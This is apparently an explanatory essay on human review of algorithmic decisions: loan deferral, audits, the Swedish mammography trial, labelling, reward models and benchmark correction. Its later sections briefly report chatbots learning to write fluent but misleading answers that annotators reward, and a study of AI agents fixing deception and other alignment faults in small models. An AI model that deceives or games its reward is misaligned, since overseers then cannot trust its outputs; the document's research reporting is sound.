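An institution can take reviewers out of individual decisions and still keep people in other roles. Designers choose what the tool predicts, auditors test it, managers can withdraw it and courts can hear complaints. Kleinberg and colleagues call the people who build algorithms their "Achilles' heel" and want the law to regulate those people's choices. The position is also compatible with automating only some decisions. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, advise officials to decide case by case whether a system would demonstrably improve on what people do now, rather than whether it is perfect.

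Critics reply that when a consistent rule is wrong, it is wrong in every similar case. If the loan tool treats seasonal farm income as unemployment, it will refuse every farmer who has one, whereas some of the 40 officers would have understood the payslips. A farmer refused by one officer could try another branch, but if all the banks in the region use the same tool, they will all refuse the farmer. Training data can spread old prejudices in the same way, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, acknowledge that algorithms as people now use them can increase the risk of discrimination.

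Supporters of automation answer that people can all make the same mistake too, as when judges deciding on bail give too much weight to the current charge. A repeated mistake also forms a pattern that an auditor can notice. If the tool has refused every seasonal farmer, the auditor can find the cause, and one correction fixes all future cases, whereas correcting 40 officers means persuading each of them, and some will later repeat the mistake.

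This answer assumes that someone looks for the pattern and that the records reveal it. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years. In lending, the records are also incomplete, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Once the tool refuses all seasonal farmers, the bank collects no new evidence that they would have repaid. Inconsistent officers would have approved a few and produced that evidence by accident. An automated bank can still collect it by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its tool would refuse, but it has to accept the extra defaults.

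## Reviewing only some cases, or the system as a whole

Some writers propose alternatives to reviewing every decision or none. Supporters of deferral want people to handle only the cases where they are likely to do better than the machine. Others think reviewers cannot do the job laws and policies give them, and that institutions should test and audit the whole system instead. A bank, for example, could defer some cases to people and also audit the whole system.

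### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that a mistaken decision costs *c* and a review costs *r*. On cases of a certain kind, the machine errs with probability *m* and a person with probability *h*. If the machine decides, a case costs *cm* on average. If a person decides, it costs *ch* + *r*. The person is the cheaper choice when *ch* + *r* is less than *cm*, which rearranges to:

*c* × (*m* − *h*) > *r*

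Whether a person should review a case depends on the gap between the machine's error rate and the person's. A machine that errs often should still decide alone if a person would err just as often. If the person would err more often, review does harm even if it costs nothing.

In an invented example, a lender has 10,000 loan applications, each mistake costs 1,000 and each review by an officer costs 20. A review therefore saves more than it costs when the tool's error rate is more than two percentage points above the officer's. In 8,000 routine applications, the tool is wrong 1% of the time and the officer 2%, perhaps because officers lose concentration. In the other 2,000, which might come from people with irregular incomes, the tool is wrong 20% of the time and the officer 10%. Under this rule, an officer reviews those 2,000 and the tool decides the rest.

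| Arrangement | Reviews | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 480 | 480,000 |
| Full review | 10,000 | 360 | 560,000 |
| Deferring the 2,000 hard files | 2,000 | 280 | 320,000 |
| Deferring 2,000 files at random | 2,000 | 456 | 496,000 |

Full review results in 120 fewer mistakes than full automation but costs more overall. The bank pays 160,000 for officers to read the routine files, on which they make 80 more mistakes than the tool would. Deferring only the hard files to officers results in the fewest mistakes and the lowest overall cost. Reviewing 2,000 files at random costs more overall than reviewing none, because only about 400 of them are hard. With these figures, deferral costs less overall than full automation only if more than about 27% of the files that reach officers are hard, so the gain depends on identifying the hard files in advance.

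The result also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If it values the harm to a wrongly refused applicant at 200 or less, no applications go to an officer under the rule. The rule also gives no weight to being heard by a person. A bank could allow for that by setting the cost of a review below its actual cost, but anyone who thinks every refused applicant is owed a hearing would reject the calculation altogether.

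### Learning when to ask

The simplest way to find the hard cases is to have the tool refer a case to a person whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1957. The method requires calibration, meaning that the tool's stated confidence must match its actual accuracy, and it doesn't account for the person's error rate.

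Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer" to fill that gap. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but often fails on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. It should also send the doctor some cases about which it is fairly confident, if they involve an illness the doctor knows well.

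Their method trains the model to reduce the errors of the model and the person together. For each case *i*, let *M* be the loss (a measure of error) if the model decides and *D* the loss if the person does. Let *s* be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it does not, and let *γ* be a fixed charge for each deferral. Training minimises the sum over all cases of:

(1 − *sᵢ*)*Mᵢ* + *sᵢ*(*Dᵢ* + *γ*)

The sum is smallest when the model defers exactly those cases where *M* exceeds *D* by more than *γ*, which is the same as the cost rule. Older methods use a constant instead of *D*. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, for example because the person never errs.

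*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) splits the job between a classifier, which makes predictions, and a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert handles each case. The two learn together, with deferral treated as one more possible answer, so the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. To train such a system, a bank would need records of its officers' past decisions and the right answers, and it may have few of either. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decisions, so they simulated the people in their experiments. They found gains in accuracy and fairness, but simulated people do not get bored or change their habits when the mix of cases changes.

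Real people do seem to behave differently when the mix of cases changes. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first showed that deferral produces an unbalanced mix. They trained three standard methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3% of the training images. When set to pass on about a tenth of all images, the methods passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. That may be sensible, since rare cases are often hard, but it means the person sees a higher proportion of them than there is among all the images.

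The researchers then asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each, and others saw a 90–10 split. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group. The reverse split had a similar effect on non-smooth galaxies. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a mixture and begin to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. That explanation is tentative, and the participants were not experts. But if the officers' error rate on the hard loan files rose from 10% to 18% for a similar reason, deferring those files would no longer help.

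Reviewers may also get better or worse over time, so a rule fitted to last year's decisions may send them the wrong cases this year. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Who reaches a person

Using a confidence threshold to choose cases for human review can fail the groups for which the model is least accurate. Jones and colleagues tested thresholds on five datasets, and in all of them average accuracy on the remaining cases rose as the model declined to answer more often. The group with the lowest accuracy gained less than others or became less accurate. In one dataset of sentence pairs, when the model declined to answer half the cases, accuracy on the rest rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a dataset of photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell.

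When people review only the cases a model is unsure about, they miss the errors it makes with high confidence. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will confidently clear some patients who have fluid but no tube, and no doctor will review their X-rays, even though their condition may not have been diagnosed yet. A loan tool that has learned to treat seasonal farm income as unemployment may likewise confidently refuse farmers and never send their files to a loan officer.

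Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before adding the threshold, and skipping uncertain cases then helped every group. The method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, information they may not have or be allowed to collect.

Deferral can also send people to a reviewer who is prejudiced against them. If loan officers are biased against a group and the tool is less so, Madras and colleagues would have the tool defer that group's cases less often. They also add a penalty during training for differences between groups in false positives and false negatives. This may reduce the disparity in errors, but members of the group would get a human decision less often than other applicants. That is acceptable if human review matters mainly because it prevents mistakes, but probably not if it matters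 because it gives people a chance to be heard.

A system with several reviewers can try to avoid the biased ones. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) built a system that chooses one or more reviewers for each case based on their past records. On a dataset of offensive posts, versions designed for fairness reduced the disparity between speakers of different dialects. Evidence from medicine is harder to find because the standard fairness tests for medical imaging do not cover deferral, as *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out.

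Deferral may also reveal personal information. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the example of a loan system whose pattern of deferrals leaks demographic information. If most applicants who have to wait for an officer are recent immigrants, anyone who learns that an applicant waited can guess that the applicant is a recent immigrant.

### The Swedish mammography trial

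A large trial in breast cancer screening tested a way to ration human attention. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although most of the women screened are healthy and radiologists are scarce. In the trial, called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

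The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

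In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI (46,345) than without it (83,231), according to Health Imaging's *AI reduces radiologists’ mammography screen-reading workload by 44%*.

The trial tested non-inferiority, meaning whether the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was at most 20% higher than with standard screening. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction in interval cancers that headlines reported could be due to chance. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (*p* = 0.031).

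ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. Some of the additional cancers found by screening might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how many.

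A person still read every image, and the AI decided which women got a second reader. The trial is therefore evidence that AI can save human effort, but it did not test letting AI clear women by itself. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals. The trial also combined triage with marks on the images, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

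Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, praised the trial's size and design in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). But he noted that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the system sent some groups to a second reader too rarely.

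Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of a further step, leaving low-risk scans to the AI alone. Using past scans, the study estimated that this would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

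### Green's objection to relying on reviewers

Deferral depends on people handling hard cases well. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that governments can assume this. Green read 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws and guidelines. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

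Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can use nominal oversight to get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions. Officials who use their discretion tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it, and Green argues that the conditions they suggest, such as explaining the algorithm to the reviewer, either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet. Like Bainbridge, Green thinks the task is part of the problem, because checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

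Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system and then blame junior staff when it fails. This objection would hold even if reviewers did better. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. Green holds those who chose to use the technology, including the chief and the companies that supplied it, more responsible than the officers.

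Courts have made a similar mistake, according to Green. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of a defendant named Loomis, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

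Human reviewers sometimes do catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. The radiologists in the Swedish trial also worked well with AI. These exceptions weaken the case for abolishing reviewers everywhere, but they fit Green's demand that an institution test each arrangement instead of assuming it works.

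### Proof before use

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, no matter how accurate it became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is, as judged by open and rigorous tests.

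If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should make all or most of the decisions, and too much human involvement could make them worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

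An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test them together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who will use the system. If staff cannot provide the intended oversight, the agency should not use that arrangement. After adopting a system, the agency should keep monitoring it, for instance by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities.

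The public, or a body accountable to it, would then have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology and to publish a report on how they intend to use it.

Experiments may not predict behaviour at work, because someone who knows they are in a study may read each file more carefully than an officer with a long queue. A council may also lack the expertise to judge a technical report, or may approve a popular but unfair system. Green acknowledges that getting the public to take part effectively remains an open problem. The approval stage was designed for public agencies and would not transfer easily to a private bank, although a bank or its regulator could still require tests before use.

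Others would change the conditions under which reviewers work. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people. A judge or doctor who gets a confident answer from a machine may stop asking colleagues for advice, and so lose some of the expertise needed to spot the machine's mistakes. Banks also wants professionals to work closely with developers, because reviewers alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias. On this view, institutions have to maintain reviewers' skill over time, since a test before launch could not guarantee that it would last.

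### Checking a random sample

Once a system is in use, an institution can estimate how often it errs without reading every case. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the loan tool's decisions at random and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random cases contain no mistakes, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with the same confidence. At 20 per review, the audit costs 6,000, while reading all 10,000 files costs 200,000.

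The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a mistake. To guard against automation bias, the auditor should judge each file before seeing the tool's answer. Even then, the auditor can check whether the tool misread a payslip, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

Sampling is especially useful alongside deferral. When the tool refers only low-confidence cases to a reviewer, nobody sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A random sample of the decisions it makes alone will include some of these mistakes, and the bank can use them to correct the deferral rule.

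Reviewers can still overlook small groups. If one applicant in 200 is a seasonal farmer and the tool wrongly refuses all of them, these refusals add only 0.5 percentage points to its overall error rate, and a random sample of 300 applicants has about a 22% chance of including none of them. The bank could sample each group separately, but this would help only if it had thought to check seasonal farmers as a group.

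AI systems, or the conditions they are used in, also change after an audit. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and audit AI systems in use. It explains that accuracy can decline when the incoming data change, even while the usual technical indicators look normal. Many of the studies propose tools or build prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic conditions. A version of Green's own challenge therefore applies to supporters of system-wide oversight, who also need to show that their safeguards work.

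### Harm that an audit finds late

The main objection to audits is that they reveal harm after people have suffered it. If a software update makes the loan tool worse the day after a quarterly audit, applicants may receive bad decisions for three months before anyone notices. And if an audit finds two mistakes in 300 files, the bank can infer that there are probably others, but not who was affected. Green makes a similar complaint about laws that let people ask for human review after an automated decision, because the damage may be done before a remedy arrives.

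Supporters can reply that the fair comparison is with how reviewers actually perform. In the loan example, 360 people receive a wrong decision even though an officer reads every file, and no one notices those mistakes at the time either. Testing before use would prevent some harm, and more frequent samples would shorten the delay. The bank could hold refusals for a day or two while an auditor checks a sample. After finding a fault, it could search its records for similar files and reopen those cases without waiting for complaints.

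These replies are weaker where nobody can undo the harm. A bank can offer the loan later and pay compensation, but a court cannot give back the weeks someone wrongly spent in jail.

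## What human correction adds in training and testing

People can prevent some of this harm by correcting a system before anyone uses it. They label examples, fix labels that look wrong, rank the system's outputs and check its answers in tests. But AI systems can now do much of this work too, and much more cheaply, so the question is what human correction adds to correction by machines.

### Labelling the examples

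A training program adjusts the bank's loan tool until its predictions match the annotators' labels as closely as possible, so the tool learns the annotators' mistakes along with their knowledge. If they label every late repayment as a default, the tool will also treat late repayments as defaults.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human labels with labels from AI models for detecting hostility towards immigrants. They collected 25,974 German comments about immigration from political parties' TikTok accounts. Six paid annotators labelled 5,000 of the comments, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled all of them. The researchers trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against human judgements kept out of training. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives hostile and other comments equal weight.

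One classifier scored 0.726 after training on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. It scored 0.760 with GPT-5.2's labels for the same comments, and 0.771 with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28. Two of the other three classifiers also scored higher with the larger set of AI labels than with the human labels, but the third scored lower.

People still contributed a great deal to this result. In a pilot, annotators making a single overall judgement often disagreed, so the researchers split the task into two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays them negatively. GPT-5.2's labels also became more useful when it answered both questions. And the researchers needed human labels to find out which classifier was better.

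Annotators can also correct an AI system's draft labels instead of labeling from scratch. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, tried this with two eye doctors in Seoul, who marked signs of diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina. In a comparison of 36 paired images, the drafts didn't significantly change the time per image, but the doctors marked significantly more lesions with the drafts, mostly tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to miss. Some of the extra marks may be AI mistakes that the doctors accepted too readily, so the higher count doesn't by itself prove that the labels were better.

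### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which cases people label next. The bank would start by having annotators label a few hundred random files and training a first version of the tool on them. That version predicts the outcome of every unlabelled file. A program picks the files with the least certain predictions, annotators label them, and the bank trains the tool again. The cycle repeats until the money or the annotators' time runs out. Deferral also sends uncertain cases to people, but it uses their answers to decide those cases rather than to train the model.

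A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a file with predicted probability of default *p*, it is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This equals 1 when *p* is 50% and about 0.19 when *p* is 3%, so the program would pick the first file. The tool would probably learn little from the second, unless its confident prediction is wrong.

Formal methods for choosing questions in this way date from the 1990s, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026). Reported savings in labelling vary widely. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark built from records of people and AI controllers working together, a model reached the same score with 300 labels chosen by uncertainty as with 400 chosen at random. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports an average saving of 64% across seven wildlife studies, but warns that such figures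 can mislead. A forest camera takes thousands of nearly identical pictures, so a small random sample might have been enough too.

Active learning therefore needs to be compared with random choice, and it often does no better. Hakimi and colleagues tested four selection methods, and none reliably beat random choice. They had already filtered out comments on other subjects, which may have left less for the methods to gain. Labels from GPT-5.2 were also a cheaper alternative. A set of 530 human labels chosen by uncertainty cost $44 and produced a worse classifier on three of the four models than the $28 set from GPT-5.2.

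Medical scans are a harder test of the idea, because only specialists can label them and each scan takes a long time. *nnActive* (2025) found that every active learning method it tested on 3D scans beat plain random choice, but none reliably beat a random method that favoured the parts of a scan containing organs or tumours over empty background. In *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026) designed a method that generally beat this stronger baseline. It reserves about two-thirds of the labelling budget for an equal number of regions from each type of structure, so that large organs do not crowd out small tumours. It also adds randomness in the early rounds, when the model's uncertainty is a poor guide. The method came out ahead across 24 combinations of dataset, budget and region size, and the researchers confirmed that it worked on four further datasets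 without adjustment.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern over eight rounds of labelling. Choosing images at random worked best at the start, when they had only 81 labelled images, and choosing a mixture of uncertain and varied images worked best later. A hospital or bank that follows this approach will not know whether it saved any work unless it also labels a random set and trains a second model, which would cancel out the work saved.

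### Relabelling suspected errors

Training can also reveal which labels are probably wrong. The bank can split its files into five parts, train the tool on four and have it predict the labels in the fifth, and repeat this until every file has a prediction from a version that was not trained on it. If the tool gives a file a 2% chance of default and the label is "defaulted", someone should look at the file again.

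Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a method of this type in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They searched ten widely used collections of images, text and audio for suspicious labels and asked people online to check them. About half of the suspicious labels were wrong, and the researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten collections.

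Those figures show why the search is useful and why a person has to check the labels it flags. Suppose 5% of a bank's 10,000 loan files have the wrong label, and the tool flags 600, half of them correctly. Annotators who reread those 600 files can fix 300 labels, while rereading 600 random files would fix about 30. If the bank reversed all 600 labels automatically, it would create as many errors as it removed.

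Disagreement between annotators is another warning sign. In the TikTok study, an expert independently relabelled 120 of the test comments and agreed with the annotators' majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the annotators had been unanimous. Limited expert time is therefore better used on the comments that divided the annotators. Some of these may have no correct label, though, because people differ over what counts as hostile.

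### Ranking outputs to train a reward model

No single label is correct for a letter explaining why the bank refused a loan, but people can often tell which of two letters is better. Developers of chatbots use such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. It gives each output a score *r*, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is:

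1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A few thousand human comparisons can therefore guide training on far more answers.

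Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI established the approach for chatbots in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare. People preferred answers from the resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to answers from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The contractors had also written example answers for the chatbot to imitate, so the gain did not come from the rankings alone.

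Selecting the most informative comparisons seems to help little here. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested this with a related technique that trains the chatbot directly on preferences between its own answers, and found little or no benefit over random selection. The experiments covered one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

A reward model learns to favor what annotators like, which may not be true. If annotators cannot tell that a fluent letter misstates the reason for a refusal, they will rank it too high, and the chatbot will learn to write similar letters. Annotators who deliberately distort their rankings have the same effect.

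### Correcting the test

Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. A grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model, compares the model's answers with the reference answers. When the grader marks an answer wrong, an expert can check whether the question has a single correct answer, then whether the reference answer is right, and finally whether the model gave the same answer in a different form.

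In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists classify 308 errors on six physics benchmarks. Flawed questions or reference answers caused 194 of the errors, the grader caused 95, and the model caused only 19. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), but the grader gave it no marks even though the reference answer was the equivalent √6*P*/18. In another, the question did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the resulting energies differed by a factor of four.

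The table shows how correction changed the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the three benchmarks that experts had written specially.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The increase on HLE-Physics is the hardest to interpret. The physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong in a separate run, and removed 86 of them as flawed. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. The removals may all have been justified, but nobody checked for flaws in the questions the model had "passed", so any wrong answer that matched a wrong reference answer still counted as correct. Three of the other benchmarks had the same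 one-sided check.

CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence than CritPt because the physicists checked all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them, and used the same grader before and after repairing 29 and dropping one. On CritPt, they had no access to the official answers, so they worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 CritPt questions they checked before they changed any wording, so most of the gap came from how the answers were graded.

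The experts in these audits corrected other people's work, but in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a model's answers led experts to correct their own. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that nobody could guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each.

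The model's first score was lower because several more of its answers differed from the reference answers. When the specialists rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Wherever they corrected a solution, the model's answer was right.

Automation bias is less likely when a physicist can recheck a calculation and find the faulty step instead of relying on the model's answer. When a model and a specialist independently reach the same number, and it is one they couldn't have guessed, both are probably right. Agreement is weaker evidence for some of the 50 problems, because their contributors had used AI tools to solve them and could have picked up an error that the tested model shares.

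On problems like these, human answers can no longer serve as the standard for scoring a machine. People still settle the disagreements, and they use the machine's output to find which cases to check, much as they do with suspicious labels. Loan files are harder to check because, although repayment records eventually show who defaulted, no calculation can show whether an annotator was right to call an applicant's income unstable.

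### Calibration, measured error rates and trust

When developers say they are confident in a system they have tested, they may mean that its stated probabilities are accurate, that they have measured its error rate precisely, or that users trust it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Calibration means matching the system's stated probabilities to how often it is right. If the loan tool makes 200 predictions with 90% confidence and annotators find that 160 are right, it is overconfident, because its accuracy is only 80%. The bank can then adjust the tool to report 80% in such cases. This requires human labels, or known outcomes, for files that the tool was not trained on.

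The source of the training labels can affect calibration too. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on labels from another AI model, Qwen3.5. A platform that sends only low-confidence comments to a moderator would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes made by the classifiers trained on AI labels, even where those classifiers make fewer mistakes overall.

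Statistical certainty concerns how precisely the developers know the error rate. Suppose the bank wants to know how often its tool misreads an applicant's income. An AI grader can check 10,000 files cheaply but makes mistakes, while annotators are reliable but can check only 500. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. It takes the machine's estimate over all the cases and adds the average human correction on a random sample:

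estimate = (average of *f* over all *N* cases) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* checked cases)

Here *f* is 1 if the grader reports an error and 0 if it does not, and *y* is the annotator's verdict on the same scale. Suppose the grader reports errors in 12% of the 10,000 files. In 5% of the 500 checked files, annotators find an error that the grader missed, and in 2% they reject one that it reported. The average correction is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12 + 3 = 15%.

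The margin of error depends on how much the corrections vary. They are +1 in 5% of files, −1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, so their variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691. Dividing by 500 gives 0.000138. The grader's average adds 0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000, or about 0.00001. The square root of the sum is 0.0122, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±2.4 points.

If the bank ignored the grader and the annotators found errors in 15% of their 500 files, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 500), or ±3.1 points. To reach ±2.4 points without the grader, the annotators would have to check about 860 files. The grader therefore saves the bank about 360 human checks, even though it was wrong about 7% of the files.

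A poor grader can make the estimate less precise. If annotators had to correct 15% of files upwards and 12% downwards, the estimate would still be 15%, but the margin would grow to ±4.6 points, and the bank would do better to use the human labels alone. Later versions of the method give an unreliable grader less weight. No version can correct the annotators' mistakes, because the calculation treats their labels as correct. If they all overlook the same misread payslip, the estimate will be wrong despite its narrow margin. The physicists' faulty solutions show that this can happen even to experts.

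Asking users to correct a system can lower their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes, and every participant saw 18 wrong results. Some participants only said whether each result was right. Others also had to correct the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for a third of the participants, fell from 90% to 70% for another third, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

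People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether it got better or worse. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections. They suggest that people remember an error better when they have had to fix it.

By contrast, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in an earlier experiment, which Honeycutt and colleagues cite, that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its results. The two findings may be compatible, since people may value control over a forecast they have to rely on but resent having to correct a system they will never use again. Lower trust could protect a loan officer from automation bias, but it could also lead the officer to ignore a tool that is usually right.

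### Training with little human correction

Training can work without human rankings when a program can check the answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, the program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training without any human examples of reasoning raised the score of one version of its model from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition for American school pupils.

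People had still chosen the problems, supplied the correct answers and written the rules for checking responses. Their mistakes matter more in training than in a test. Ansari and colleagues warn that a model trained on flawed questions may be rewarded for wrong answers and penalised for correct reasoning. If a grader rejects the correct answer *P*/(3√6), for instance, the model learns to avoid it.

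AI feedback replaces human rankings where no program can check the answer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a chatbot criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of written principles. An AI model then used the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and its choices trained the reward model. People wrote the principles and still ranked answers for helpfulness. For harmlessness, a page of principles replaced thousands of separate human judgements. The page is easier to inspect, but a mistake in it can affect every choice the AI model makes.

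*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a further step, automating the search for better training methods. The study covered ten faults found in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion and following disguised harmful instructions. For each fault, five AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how far a method moved the model from its original results towards perfect results on several benchmarks.

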